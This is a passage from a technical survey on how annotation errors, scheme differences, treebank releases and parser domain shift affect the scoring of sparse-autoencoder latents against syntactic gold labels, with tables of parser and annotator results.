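The advantage of UD over SUD is the result least likely to carry over to latents. A structural probe uses the whole activation vector to compare pairs of words, whereas a latent has one value on each token and no tree distance to anything. SUD also keeps UD's part-of-speech tags, so switching between the schemes cannot change a latent's score for ADP or AUX. The choice could matter for latents that researchers match to roots, relation labels or depth, but only a new test could show which scheme it would favor. Kulmizev and colleagues found that their probe identified roots slightly better in SUD than in UD, despite its lower overall score in SUD, so the better-scoring scheme may depend on what the latent is supposed to detect.

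The effects of distance and diversity should partly carry over from probes to single latents. Relations with a few fixed forms, such as the link between a noun and the possessive *'s*, suit both, because a latent can respond to the word itself. Bondielli and colleagues' study of GUM found the same pattern for parts of speech, with small groups of latents for most closed classes. Head diversity may be the wrong measure for other relations. In a search for a latent that fires on every subject, the variety of subjects might matter more than the variety of verbs, although Vigneaux and colleagues found no clear effect of dependents on their probe.

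The problem of label count also applies to latents. A latent that responds to words after forms of *buy* might match FrameNet's Goods well and VerbNet's Theme hardly at all, because most themes occur with other verbs. That difference would not be evidence that FrameNet describes the model better. As with the randomised BERT, researchers need to establish a baseline for each scheme before they compare scores, and to check how the labels in each corpus were assigned.

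The semantic-role results from BERT also need to be retested on left-to-right models, which most SAE research studies, because BERT can use the whole sentence. In *Mary bought a car*, a left-to-right model has processed the verb by the time it reaches *car*, but not when it reaches *Mary*. A latent might therefore appear to encode the roles of objects but not of subjects simply because of English word order.

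Layer effects are the easiest to overlook, since researchers usually train each SAE on a single layer. The English PropBank and FrameNet probes drew their information about verbs from different layers of the same model. If latents follow that pattern, FrameNet would seem to be the better description with an SAE from a lower layer, and PropBank with one from a middle layer. A comparison of schemes therefore needs SAEs from several layers.

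## Annotator experiments and treebank audits

Many annotators start from a parser's output and miss some of its mistakes, and treebank maintainers keep changing labels for years after the first release. A gold label can therefore reflect a parser's errors or a maintainer's policy as well as the grammar of the sentence. Comparisons between schemes nevertheless assume that annotators applied each scheme correctly.

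### Correcting a parser's output

Annotating from scratch is slow, so many projects since the Penn Treebank have asked people to correct software-generated annotations instead. This risks anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a value they have already seen. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this effect on 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from essays by learners of English.

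The five students had two months of training and several months of experience annotating similar essays. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four of them different tasks. One annotated the sentence from scratch, with Penn tags and a UD tree, and another corrected that annotation. A third corrected the output of the Turbo tagger and parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the Stanford tagger and RBG parser. The students making corrections did not know whether the labels came from a person or a program. The researchers then scored both programs against the three resulting gold versions of each sentence.

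| Gold version | Turbo LAS | RBG LAS | Turbo tag accuracy | Stanford tag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 | 95.32 | 95.59 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 | 97.62 | 96.64 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 | 96.43 | 97.76 |

The two parsers tie on human gold, but each scores higher than the other on gold that students made by correcting its output. Turbo's trees differed from human gold on about 18% of words, yet the students who corrected those trees changed only about 11%. Each parser also scored higher on gold made from the other parser's output than on human gold. Both parsers were trained on the English Web Treebank (EWT) and probably shared tendencies that the students didn't correct. The learners' grammatical mistakes don't explain the effect, because it also appeared in corrected versions of the essays.

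Some of this leniency could be harmless, since a person may accept a reasonable analysis they would not have chosen. To check, the fifth student ranked the versions wherever they differed, again without knowing the source. These judges preferred human gold to Turbo-based gold in 64% of 199 tag disagreements and 64% of 444 head disagreements. They preferred it to RBG-based gold in 57% of tag disagreements, which was not statistically significant, and 61% of head disagreements. Correcting parser output therefore gave worse labels on average, though far from always.

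Most of the loss in annotation quality came from labels that only one parser had proposed. Judges preferred the human tag in 85% of the 48 cases where a student had accepted a tag proposed by Turbo alone, compared with 52% of the 243 cases where both taggers had proposed the accepted tag. Berzak and colleagues conclude that labels several parsers agree on are good enough to save annotators time.

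For interpreting latents, however, the shared labels may be the bigger problem. If judges have no clear preference between two analyses, the treebank gets whichever one the software produced, probably the same one wherever the same surface pattern occurs. A latent that responds to that pattern would then get an inflated score, like the latent for *that* after a verb in the earlier example.

Manning notes in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* that past participles in the Penn Treebank are often mistagged as past tense (VBD) when no auxiliary is next to them. He suspects that the original tagger made these errors and annotators overlooked them. Measured against these labels, a latent that fires only on participles right after *has* or *was* would look more precise than one that fires on all participles.

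Treebank builders still correct software output. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) describes a treebank of medieval Latin inventories built in nine rounds. In each round, a model labelled 200 sentences, an expert corrected them, and the next model trained on the result. The share of tokens that needed correction fell from 54% to 14–18%. The models clearly improved, but anchoring could account for part of the fall, and the correction rate alone doesn't show how much.

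Models can also help check annotations. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) compared a model's labels with the experts' in a Tagalog corpus and re-examined the sentences where the two differed. It corrected 15% of the sentences with conflicting tags and 20% of those with conflicting relations. This method can't find mistakes that the model and the experts share.

### How far trained annotators agree

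Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without any influence from a parser by having two people annotate each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch. Two others then reviewed one version each. After review, the versions agreed on 95.65% of tags and 94.17% of heads. They agreed on both the head and the relation label for 90.33% of words, up from 88.32% before review, so experienced annotators who had trained together still differed on about one word in ten.

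Agreement looks higher when annotators start from the same software output. In an early Penn Treebank experiment that Manning recounts, two annotators disagreed on 7.2% of tags when they worked from scratch, but on 4.1% when they corrected a tagger's output. He thinks some of the extra agreement came from both annotators adopting the tagger's conventions.

Recent UD projects report similar figures. *Building UD Cairo for Old English in the Classroom* (Levine, Min and Zeldes, 2025) found that experienced annotators agreed on 94.15% of heads and on 88.30% of heads and labels together, though on only 20 sentences. *A UD Treebank for Bohairic Coptic* (2025) reports agreement of about 95% for heads and for labels, compared with scores in the 80s for novices on an earlier Coptic treebank, so experience reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

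Tagger accuracy can exceed human agreement. The best Stanford tagger that Berzak and colleagues cite was 97.24% accurate on Penn newspaper text. A tagger learns from the treebank how its annotators resolved arbitrary cases, which can't be learned from the guidelines alone. A probe trained on the treebank's labels also learns these choices, but an SAE latent is trained without labels, so human agreement is the fairer benchmark for latents.

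Published treebanks rarely show where annotators disagreed. For *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of SUD treebanks for African languages, annotators discussed their differences until each sentence had a single agreed analysis. Someone who scores latents against such a treebank cannot tell which labels the annotators initially disagreed on.

### Slips and debatable cases

Two annotators may disagree because one of them slipped, or because the word fits more than one category. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, tried to find out which is more common. They asked people with linguistics degrees to tag English text using 12 coarse parts of speech and no guidelines for hard cases. The paper gives these examples of common disagreements:

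- In *Noam goes out tonight*, *out* could be an adposition or a particle, and *tonight* an adverb or a noun.
- In *Noam likes social media*, *social* could be an adjective or a noun.
- In *Noam likes his car*, *his* could be a determiner or a pronoun.

*His* occupies the same position as *the*, but it refers to a person, as *he* does. A scheme can settle by rule whether *his* is a determiner or a pronoun, and English UD treebanks tag it as a pronoun. A scheme can also remove a dispute by merging categories, as UD does when it tags verb particles such as *out* as adpositions.

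Annotators disagreed over the same pairs of tags in newspaper text, tweets and transcribed speech, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.87. Random slips would not produce such a regular pattern. The researchers then searched part of the Penn Treebank for identical word sequences with conflicting tags, and asked three linguists whether each tag was plausible in its context. Only about 20% of the conflicting annotations were real errors. The researchers estimate that less than 2% of all annotations had no linguistic justification. They also showed ten hard cases to nine linguistics faculty members, who disagreed with one another on eight.

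The 20% figure is probably too low for a finer tagset, because asking whether a tag is plausible is a lenient test, and 12 coarse tags omit distinctions that usually have a right answer, such as past tense against past participle. Manning examined 100 mistakes by a tagger on Penn text and traced just over half to the labels. In 15.5% of the cases, the gold tag was plainly wrong. For example, *hit* in *got hit* was tagged as a base form. In another 28%, the guidelines gave no rule and annotators had been inconsistent. They tagged expressions like *the '30s* as numbers about as often as plural nouns. A further 12% were unclear in context, such as whether *discontinued* in *discontinued operations* is an adjective or a participle.

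He also wrote a couple of hundred rules to correct the treebank and retrained the same kind of tagger. Correcting both the training and test labels raised accuracy from 97.28% to 97.75%. Correcting only the test labels raised it to 97.38%, although the tagger had not changed. Correcting only the training labels lowered it to 97.21%, presumably because the test labels still contained flaws that the original tagger had learned to reproduce. Of these corrections, only those to the test labels have a counterpart for latents.

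*THIVLVC* (Pommeret, Wagret and Deret, 2026) found similar problems in Latin UD trees. The study used a language model to revise a parser's output, then collected 300 disagreements between this system and the gold trees. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing which analysis was which. Both annotators preferred the system's analysis in 89 cases and the gold analysis in 78. But their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the sample contains only disagreements, so it can't be used to estimate the treebank's overall error rate.

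Their examples range from slips to real ambiguity. The gold trees label the preposition *ex* as a clause marker in one sentence and correctly as a case marker in another. They also label the same prepositional phrase with the verb *pertinere* ("to pertain") as an argument in one sentence but not in the next. Two Latin treebanks follow different but reasonable conventions for *unde* ("whence"). In one line of Seneca, *hic* can mean either "this" or "here", and neither the text nor the guidelines settle which.

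*Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of annotator disagreement that separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. Slips are mostly random, but debatable cases cluster on particular words and constructions, so they can badly affect a few latents without affecting the rest.

### One text, several releases

New UD releases often change old labels. Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, audited the two largest English treebanks, EWT and GUM, over six releases. For every release, they trained parsers on each treebank and tested them on both. They used only the GUM documents present in release 2.6, so that new text could not affect the results. The table gives LAS, averaged over three runs.

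| Trained on | Tested on | Release 2.6 | Release 2.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | EWT | 90.24 | 90.90 |
| GUM | EWT | 81.78 | 84.27 |
| GUM | GUM | 87.90 | 89.48 |
| EWT | GUM | 83.89 | 84.74 |

The parser trained on GUM gained 2.5 points on EWT with no new text, so the improvement must come from changes in the annotation. It is less certain whether the two treebanks are converging, because the gap between the two parsers shrank from 8.5 points to 6.6 on EWT but grew from 4.0 to 4.7 on GUM. Differences in genre probably explain part of both gaps.

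Many of the changes were to tagging policy. In release 2.7, EWT's maintainers retagged many *wh*-words as subordinating conjunctions (SCONJ). By release 2.11, both treebanks had switched to tagging *wh*-words that introduce subordinate clauses as adverbs (ADV). In release 2.8, adjectives and verbs inside names were no longer tagged as proper nouns, so *Glowing* in *the Glowing Sea* was retagged as a verb.

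Such changes alter a latent's score just as a switch to another tagset would. Suppose a latent fires on 200 conjunctions such as *because* and *if*, and on 50 subordinating uses of words like *when*. If a release tags all 250 as SCONJ, the latent has perfect precision and recall. If the next release moves those 50 to ADV, precision falls to 0.80 and F1 to 0.89. A researcher might conclude that the latent is imprecise, or that a newer SAE is worse than an older one scored on the earlier release. Papers that score latents should therefore name the treebank release, and comparisons between SAEs should use the same release.

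Even in release 2.11, EWT and GUM followed different rules for some phrases. In *Page 3*, EWT labeled *3* as a numeric modifier, whereas GUM reserved that label for counting, as in *3 pages*. EWT treated *Hong Kong* as a compound headed by *Kong*, while GUM treated it as a name headed by *Hong*. A latent that fires on the first word of place names could therefore match heads in GUM and dependents in EWT.

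Similar problems affect other corpora. *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025), which combines three treebanks of conversations with children, gives an example from the earlier annotation where particles of phrasal verbs were tagged as adpositions but had the relation label for adverbial modifiers. In *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, Wisniewski and Yvon (2019) argue that a tagger's poor results on a new UD corpus may come partly from annotation differences between the training and test sets.

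The choice of treebank can also affect the quantities that researchers look for in a model. *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (Chen, 2026) compared pairs of UD treebanks for 38 languages. The average distance between a word and its head differed by 0.19 words between two treebanks of the same language, about as much as it differs between UD and SUD in Kulmizev and colleagues' English data. When Chen replaced one treebank with another, nearly 40% of the pairwise rankings of languages reversed. Only three of the 38 pairs matched in genre, period and other respects, so these differences reflect the choice of texts as well as annotation. They are still a reason to use more than one treebank when testing a latent that seems to track dependency distance.

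### Labels converted from another scheme

EWT and GUM differ partly because software converted EWT from phrase-structure trees, while GUM's annotators originally used Stanford dependencies. *All Roads Lead to UD* tested both routes to UD on 8,300 tokens from GUM that had hand-checked UD trees.

| Starting point | Wrong head | Wrong relation label |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Stanford dependencies plus other annotations | 0.45% | 0.42% |
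| Gold Stanford dependencies alone | 1.73% | 1.38% |
| Hand-corrected phrase-structure trees | 10.62% | 10.44% |

When a parser produced the phrase-structure trees from plain text and no one corrected them, just under 20% of the results were wrong.

Converting hand-corrected phrase-structure trees to UD still produced many errors because the trees often don't specify a phrase's function. A noun phrase at the start of a sentence may be an object, a time expression or the name of the person addressed, but the software sometimes labels it as a subject. The label "obl", which UD uses for phrases like *from the room* in *chased the cat from the room*, accounted for about 15% of the wrong labels. Conversion errors would lower the score of a latent that accurately tracked such phrases more than the score of a latent for determiners, whose attachment is usually obvious.

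The better route also makes systematic mistakes. UD treats *World Bank* as a compound headed by *Bank*, but a personal name such as *Frank Bank* as a flat sequence. The converter must therefore distinguish personal names from other names. It labels *Wells Fargo* a compound because it is an organisation, although the name arguably has no internal structure. A latent for unstructured names that fired on *Wells Fargo* would appear to make an error each time.

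The 10% error rate doesn't apply to the published EWT, which people have corrected since its conversion. The test trees also lacked some details of full Penn annotation that would have helped the software. But the conversion from phrase-structure trees may still affect EWT's annotation. In release 2.2, links that cross other links made up 0.46% of all links in EWT and 0.79% in GUM. This gap could arise because crossing links are hard to recover from phrase-structure trees, but differences in genre could also explain it.

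### Labels that a probe can memorise

Correct labels can also mislead if the test is too easy. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a classifier predicts a label from the activations for one or two stretches of text. The paper looks for test items that a classifier could label correctly without any information about context, by memorising the same item from the training data.

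For part-of-speech tags, this worked for 90% of test items in EWT and 97% in the Penn Treebank. The researchers then removed these items and compared probes on trained BERT and on BERT with random weights. The table shows results for linear probes. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the drops that the paper reports.

| Dataset | Solved by memorising | Trained BERT, all items | Trained BERT, harder items | Random BERT, all items | Random BERT, harder items |
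|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT tags | 90% | 94% | 80% | 63% | 26% |
| Penn tags | 97% | 97% | 83% | 66% | 25% |
| EWT relations | 38% | 76% | 69% | 46% | 33% |
| Penn relations | 62% | 87% | 79% | 53% | 34% |

On EWT tags, the gap between the trained and random models grew from about 31 points to 54. Trained BERT therefore encodes something beyond word identity, but the full test set understates the difference between the two models. Analysts could apply the same filter to latents to separate those that respond to a fixed list of words from those that respond to how a word is used in context.

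However, the filter tends to keep annotation errors. If an annotator mistakenly gives a word a tag it doesn't normally have, memorising fails on that token, so it is likely to end up among the harder items. Only about 3% of the Penn test items remain after filtering, and the treebank's early documentation also put the tagging error rate at about 3%. Errors can't make up most of the remaining items, because the probe on trained BERT still got 83% of those items right and no probe can predict random errors. But errors could account for a good part of the other 17%. Someone should recheck these labels by hand before using them to judge latents.

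### Latents that fire on disputed words

No published study appears to have tested SAE latents on words whose labels annotators dispute, so the following predictions are inferences from the experiments on people, taggers and probes.

High average agreement offers little protection to a latent that fires mainly on disputed words. Let $d$ be the share of its activity that falls on such words, and $m$ the share of those words that carry the label the analyst is testing. If all its other firings are correct, then

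$$\text{apparent precision} = 1-d(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.6$, a latent with 5% of its activity on disputed words has a precision of 0.98. A latent with 90% of its activity on these words has a precision of 0.64, even if it responds to a single, consistent property.

Manning counted 114 instances of *worth* in the Penn Treebank's newspaper text, of which annotators had tagged 65 as adjectives, 39 as nouns and 10 as prepositions. A latent that fired on every *worth* and on nothing else would have a precision of 0.57 as an adjective latent. Some of the noun tags reflect a different use, as in *net worth*. But an early Penn manual classified *worth* as a preposition in phrases like *worth ten dollars*, while a later one mostly treated it as an adjective. If annotators had followed the early manual consistently, the same latent would have had much higher precision as a preposition latent.

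Scores for such latents should also vary more than most between treebanks and releases, since maintainers often revise the rules for difficult words.

The pattern of apparent errors could help distinguish a disputed category from a noisy latent. Annotators confuse the same pairs of tags in different kinds of text, so if the problem is the boundary between nouns and adjectives, an adjective latent's false positives should mostly be words like *stone* in *stone lion*. If the false positives are scattered over unrelated categories, the latent is probably imprecise. A stricter test would be to have several people label the relevant words from scratch and to compare the latent's activation with the share who choose each label.

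Without such checks, an analyst who keeps only latents with high F1 would tend to discard those that fire on disputed words. The remaining latents would mostly cover parts of grammar where annotators agree, so the model's categories would look more like the treebank's than they are.

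## Parser evaluations outside the training domain

Researchers mostly inspect latents on text that has no gold labels. This text may consist of web pages, code, chat logs or documents in dozens of languages, whereas English parsers usually learn from a few hundred thousand words, much of it edited prose. A parser will still produce a normal-looking tree for a shopping list or a line of Python. Parsers lost several points of LAS even when moved between EWT and GUM, two English treebanks that use the same annotation scheme. The losses are larger on less familiar text and occur mostly in particular relations and word classes.

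### Eight unfamiliar genres

For *GENTLE*, Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (2023) collected 17,797 tokens from eight kinds of text that the English UD treebanks lacked, and annotated them by GUM's rules. They trained Stanza, a widely used tagger and parser, on GUM's 12 genres and then ran it on plain text, so Stanza also had to split the text into words. The tags are from the Penn tagset.

| Text | Words absent from GUM | Tag accuracy | UAS | LAS |
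|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUM test set | – | 97.46 | 89.49 | 87.21 |
| Threat letters | 5% | 93.74 | 86.37 | 82.77 |
| Esports commentary | 8% | 95.89 | 83.99 | 78.84 |
| Medical notes | 22% | 92.93 | 81.15 | 77.64 |
| Legal documents | 17% | 89.71 | 77.23 | 73.95 |
| Poetry | 11% | 91.51 | 76.74 | 71.70 |
| Dictionary entries | 11% | 90.74 | 75.39 | 70.78 |
| Mathematical proofs | 24% | 78.76 | 71.23 | 65.58 |
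| Course syllabuses | 24% | 75.22 | 63.99 | 59.94 |

LAS across all eight genres was 72.38, so the share of words with a wrong head or label more than doubled, from 13% on GUM's own test set to 28%.

New vocabulary explains only part of the drop, since medical notes have twice as many unseen words as poetry but a higher LAS. Layout and notation also matter. The syllabuses consist largely of bulleted noun phrases such as *Week 3 - JavaScript Fundamentals*, and the proofs are full of symbols that the tagger mislabels. The syllabuses came from GitHub, and similar pages are common in the web text used to train language models.

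Some of the errors start with word division, which was much worse on syllabuses than on GUM. In *DPH Parser*, Ghaly (2026) ran Stanza's standard English model on the same eight genres with the treebank's own word boundaries and got a UAS of 84.52 instead of 76.71. That model had also been trained on more treebanks, so word division accounts for only some of the difference. An analyst who aligns subwords with a parser's words has to deal with word division errors before considering grammar.

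To find out how hard the texts are for people, Aoyama and colleagues had a second person annotate a short opening passage from each genre. Compared with the gold trees, these annotations had a LAS of 84.66, while Stanza had 76.22 on the same passages with the correct word boundaries. In the proofs the gap was enormous, at 83.55 for the person and 50.65 for Stanza. In poetry it was less than one point. Dictionary entries were hard for both, at 73.01 and 59.00. (Each genre contributed only 200 to 250 tokens, so these figures are rough.)

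Hand annotation would therefore help a great deal with a latent that fires on mathematical symbols, but less with one that fires on dictionary notation. In the legal citation *410 U.S. 113*, one annotator chose the case number as the head and another chose the volume. Whether a latent appeared to fire on the heads of citations would depend on who had annotated the text.

### Conversations with children

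*CAIT* (Padovani, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests parsers on conversations between children and adults. It compares several parsers trained on the gold trees of UD-English-CHILDES with two that were not trained on such data. The 9,591 test sentences come from different collections than the training sentences. The table gives results for the best version of each parser.

| Parser | Training data | UAS | LAS |
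|---|---|---|---|
| SuPar | CHILDES | 94.91 | 92.51 |
| Stanza | CHILDES | 94.16 | 91.40 |
| DiaParser | CHILDES | 93.03 | 89.71 |
| Stanza, off the shelf | other English UD treebanks | 89.18 | 85.19 |
| MaChAmp | CHILDES | – | 79.00 |
| spaCy, off the shelf | OntoNotes (not UD) | 68.11 | 61.45 |

The best CHILDES parser gave 7.5% of words a wrong head or label, compared with 14.8% for off-the-shelf Stanza. When Padovani and colleagues added 10,000 automatically parsed sentences to SuPar's training data, its labeled attachment score fell to 91.20.

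With an LAS of 85, off-the-shelf Stanza still made at least one mistake in 36% of these sentences, which are only six words long on average. Such mistakes matter when describing a latent that seems to track a property of the whole tree, such as its depth. In the children's speech, Stanza did worst on utterances of up to three words, so the difficulty comes from unfamiliar kinds of utterance rather than long sentences.

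The error rates by relation are more useful to an analyst than the average. Four relations stand out among those that off-the-shelf Stanza handled badly and the CHILDES parser handled much better.

| Relation | Example | Off-the-shelf Stanza's usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| conj (items in a list) | *purple blue green* | makes the last item the root and the others its modifiers |
| vocative (names used in address) | *Thomas*, *sweetheart* | makes the name the root or an object |
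| parataxis (loosely added phrases) | *haven't you?* | fits the phrase into the clause, for example as a complement |
| reparandum (abandoned starts) | *I'm sure I'm sure* | labels the fragment as a function word or makes it the root |

These mistakes are regular, so they can lead to a false description of a latent as well as a low score. A latent that fires on the items of an unpunctuated list would look like a latent for adjectival or numeric modifiers when measured against Stanza's labels. People also leave commas out of chat messages, so a latent for names used in address could be mistaken for an object latent there too.

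Padovani and colleagues compared the two parsers on 583 relative clauses that other researchers had identified by hand. The CHILDES parser found 92.1% of them, and off-the-shelf Stanza found 84.0%. A latent that detected relative clauses perfectly would therefore appear to have a precision of 0.92 when scored against the CHILDES parser's labels and 0.84 when scored against Stanza's.

Testing on sentences written by a language model would have hidden most of this problem. The researchers built two taggers that sort utterances into types such as imperatives and *wh*-questions, one using output from the CHILDES parser and the other using output from off-the-shelf Stanza. On 1,000 real utterances, the first was 92.32% accurate and the second 89.79%. On 800 generated utterances, the figures were 92.00% and 91.87%. An analyst who tests a parser on generated examples before using it on real text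 could easily conclude that domain shift is not a problem.

Some disagreements in the CHILDES test come from errors in the gold labels. Under UD's English guidelines, *grape* in *grape juice* is a compound, but about 5% of such nouns in the treebank are labeled as prepositional modifiers (nmod). The CHILDES parser mostly predicted compounds there and was marked wrong even though it followed the guidelines. About 3.5% of possessive pronouns are mislabeled as determiners, and the parser learned to reproduce that error.

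### Medieval inventories, one word class at a time

Pizzorno's treebank of Latin inventories, described in the previous section as an example of correcting a parser's output, also shows how badly existing parsers can do on historical text. The documents list household goods in Marseille between 1258 and 1446. Nearly nine in ten sentences begin with *item*, most of those contain no verb, and many of the names for objects are Occitan. Stanza models trained on five Latin treebanks had LAS scores between 28 and 62. After nine rounds of correction and retraining on the inventories, a Stanza model reached 92. (The test trees were themselves corrections of parser output, so anchoring may have raised some of these scores.)

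Of the five models, the one trained on early medieval charters, the closest match in genre, had the highest labeled attachment score (LAS). But it did worse than a model trained on Dante's Latin on seven of the eleven measures, so similarity of genre is not a reliable way to choose a parser. Upgrading to a newer release of Stanza lowered the charter model's LAS from 62 to 54, perhaps because the newer version was trained on different data.

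Pizzorno reports tag accuracy by word class for one of the five models, which was trained on the works of Thomas Aquinas and related authors. Accuracy averaged 80% but ranged from 98.1% for adpositions to 49.1% for adjectives. The tagger misses a share $b = 0.509$ of adjectives, so by the label-error formulas from the conceptual section, a latent that detects adjectives perfectly has an apparent precision of $1-b$, or 0.49.

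Recall depends on how many other words the tagger wrongly labels as adjectives. If it mislabeled none, recall would be 1 and F1 would be $2(1-b)/(2-b)$, or 0.66. If it wrongly included as many words as it omitted, recall and F1 would both be 0.49. The table gives the same calculation for four classes.

| Word class | Tag accuracy | Apparent precision of a perfect latent | F1, no wrong inclusions | F1, as many inclusions as omissions |
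|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adpositions | 98.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Nouns | 80.3% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Determiners | 63.6% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Adjectives | 49.1% | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

All four latents are perfect, yet an analyst with a cut-off of 0.7 would keep the first two and reject the adjective latent. If the errors are random, an adposition latent with 40% of its activity on other words would have an apparent precision of at least 0.59 and so rank above the perfect adjective latent.

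Overall accuracy was even more misleading early in the retraining. After two rounds of correction, the new model tagged 71.8% of all words correctly but only 3.7% of adpositions, mostly mistaking common prepositions such as *de* and *in* for conjunctions or numerals. A latent that fired on every preposition and nothing else would have had an apparent precision of 0.04 against these labels. Pizzorno rules out inconsistent annotation and a shortage of prepositions in the training data as causes, and suspects that the tagger adjusted too strongly to a small sample made up mostly of nouns and numerals. Four more rounds brought accuracy on adpositions back to 97.2%.

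The determiner score may include some scheme mismatch, because Latin treebanks differ in which words they tag as determiners and which as pronouns. In one of the five treebanks, 3.7% of words are tagged as determiners and 12.4% as pronouns, while in another the figures are 9.7% and 8.8%. The treebanks also differ on auxiliaries. Three include only *sum* ("to be"), one adds *habeo* ("to have") and another adds *eo* ("to go"). A tagger that learned one of these conventions perfectly would still be marked wrong on some words in text annotated under another.

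### When a correct tree scores badly

Mismatch can be far larger when the parser follows a different scheme altogether. Ghaly built a parser from 148 hand-written rules and compared it with the parsers Stanza and spaCy on English UD data. Stanza had a UAS of 89.12 on the development sets and 88.67 on the test sets, while spaCy had 56.91 and 58.59. At face value, spaCy gives about two words in five the wrong head. Ghaly found spaCy's scores surprisingly low and pointed out that the experiment used its smallest model, without training on UD.

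Another cause, according to Padovani and colleagues, is that spaCy's English models do not produce UD trees. They were trained on phrase-structure trees that software had converted to a different dependency scheme. In that scheme, a preposition is the head of its noun, as in SUD, and the verb *be* is the head of a sentence like *the cat is in the room*. UD makes *room* the root of this sentence and attaches *cat*, *is* and *in* to it. Only the two instances of *the* have the same head in both schemes, so a flawless spaCy tree would have a UAS of 2/6, or 33%.

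Before scoring spaCy, Padovani and colleagues translated its relation labels into UD's and repaired a few malformed trees. Translating the labels improves LAS but doesn't change which word is the head, so the UAS of 68.11 should still include nearly all of the mismatch in heads.

Both studies used the same CHILDES test set, and both report a UAS of 89.18 for off-the-shelf Stanza. Ghaly's small spaCy model scored 67.57, half a point less than the much larger transformer model that Padovani and colleagues used. On the development set the difference was 2.7 points. Model size therefore explains little of the gap of more than 20 points between the small spaCy model and Stanza.

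The scores on different treebanks also suggest a mismatch between annotation schemes. The small spaCy model scored 13.6 points higher on conversations with children than on GUM, whereas Stanza scored 1.9 points lower. If unfamiliar text were spaCy's main problem, it should have scored poorly on the conversations. GUM's sentences are three times as long and probably contain more of the prepositional phrases that the two schemes treat differently.

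The remaining gap combines mismatch with spaCy's genuine mistakes. Let $S$ be Stanza's UAS, $u$ spaCy's UAS against UD trees, and $q$ the UAS that spaCy would get against gold trees in its own scheme. Then

$$S - u = (S - q) + (q - u)$$

The first term is the part due to parser quality, and the second is the part due to mismatch. Neither study measured $q$, so the table covers three assumed values.

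| Assumed $q$ | Mismatch on CHILDES, transformer model (gap 21.1 points) | Mismatch on all test sets, small model (gap 30.1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11.9 points (56%) | 21.4 points (71%) |
| 85 | 16.9 points (80%) | 26.4 points (88%) |
| 88 | 19.9 points (94%) | 29.4 points (98%) |

Even if spaCy were nine points less accurate on CHILDES under its own annotation scheme than Stanza is under UD, the mismatch between the schemes would explain more than half of the gap between their scores there. Across all the test sets, the mismatch probably explains at least 70% of the gap. Converting the UD gold trees, including their heads, to spaCy's scheme and scoring spaCy against them would replace the assumed $q$ with a measured value.

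Stanza's average is also slightly inflated. Its scores on both parts of CHILDES exactly match those in Padovani and colleagues' study, so both studies almost certainly used the same model, whose training data included EWT, GUM, PUD and Pronouns. PUD and Pronouns exist only as test sets, so Stanza was apparently tested on sentences from its training data. Weighted by treebank size, its UAS is 91.1 on these four treebanks and 87.2 on the other eight.

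Padovani and colleagues conclude that their parsers' advantage over Stanza and spaCy shows the importance of in-domain training. The Stanza comparison supports that conclusion, but the spaCy comparison mostly reflects a difference in grammar. Ghaly's remark that the rule-based parser is only a few points behind spaCy has the same weakness.

A low UAS against UD is therefore a poor reason to reject spaCy's trees when describing latents. Mixing schemes, however, can lead to false conclusions. Suppose a latent fires on the main verb in most sentences and on *is* in sentences like *the cat is in the room*. It matches the root well in spaCy's trees, but doesn't match the root in Stanza's trees for any sentence of the second kind. If one researcher used spaCy to find the latent and another used Stanza to check it, the second might wrongly report a failed replication.

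### Language models as annotators

Many languages have no good parser, so a researcher may ask a language model for the labels instead. *AfriSUD* tests this on its own SUD treebanks for nine African languages, including Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Yorùbá. The models received each sentence already divided into words, with zero, one or five annotated examples, and had to supply each word's tag, head and relation. The table compares two of the models with Stanza parsers trained on the treebanks.

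| Annotator | Tag accuracy | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, no examples | 80.2 | 65.8 | 42.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, five examples | 86.7 | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 76.4 | 40.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.2, five examples | 83.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Stanza, trained on the treebanks | 88.4 | 84.4 | 77.5 |

Five examples raised Gemini's UAS by 7 points and its LAS by 17. They can hardly have taught it much Yorùbá or Hausa, so many of the earlier label errors were probably failures to follow SUD's conventions. Newer models may well do better, but they too must infer an unfamiliar convention from the prompt.

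Two relations specific to SUD make the problem clearer. The label "comp:svc" marks serial verb constructions, in which several verbs form one clause without a conjunction, and "comp:poss" marks possessive constructions. Without examples, Gemini found the right head for 46% of the first and 65% of the second but never got both head and label right. It used broader labels instead. Of its errors on serial verbs, 45% had the label for modifiers (mod) and 23% the label for objects (comp:obj). For possessives, the shares were 14% and 42%. Five examples raised the LAS for possessives only to 7.5%. (This result mostly concerns Kinyarwanda, since the possessive label is rare or absent in the other eight treebanks.)

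Suppose a latent fires on exactly the words that human annotators labelled "comp:svc". If an analyst scored it against Gemini's labels, its precision would be 0 for serial verbs, about 0.45 for modifiers and about 0.23 for objects. The analyst would probably call it an imprecise modifier latent, and the category it tracks perfectly would not appear among the candidates.

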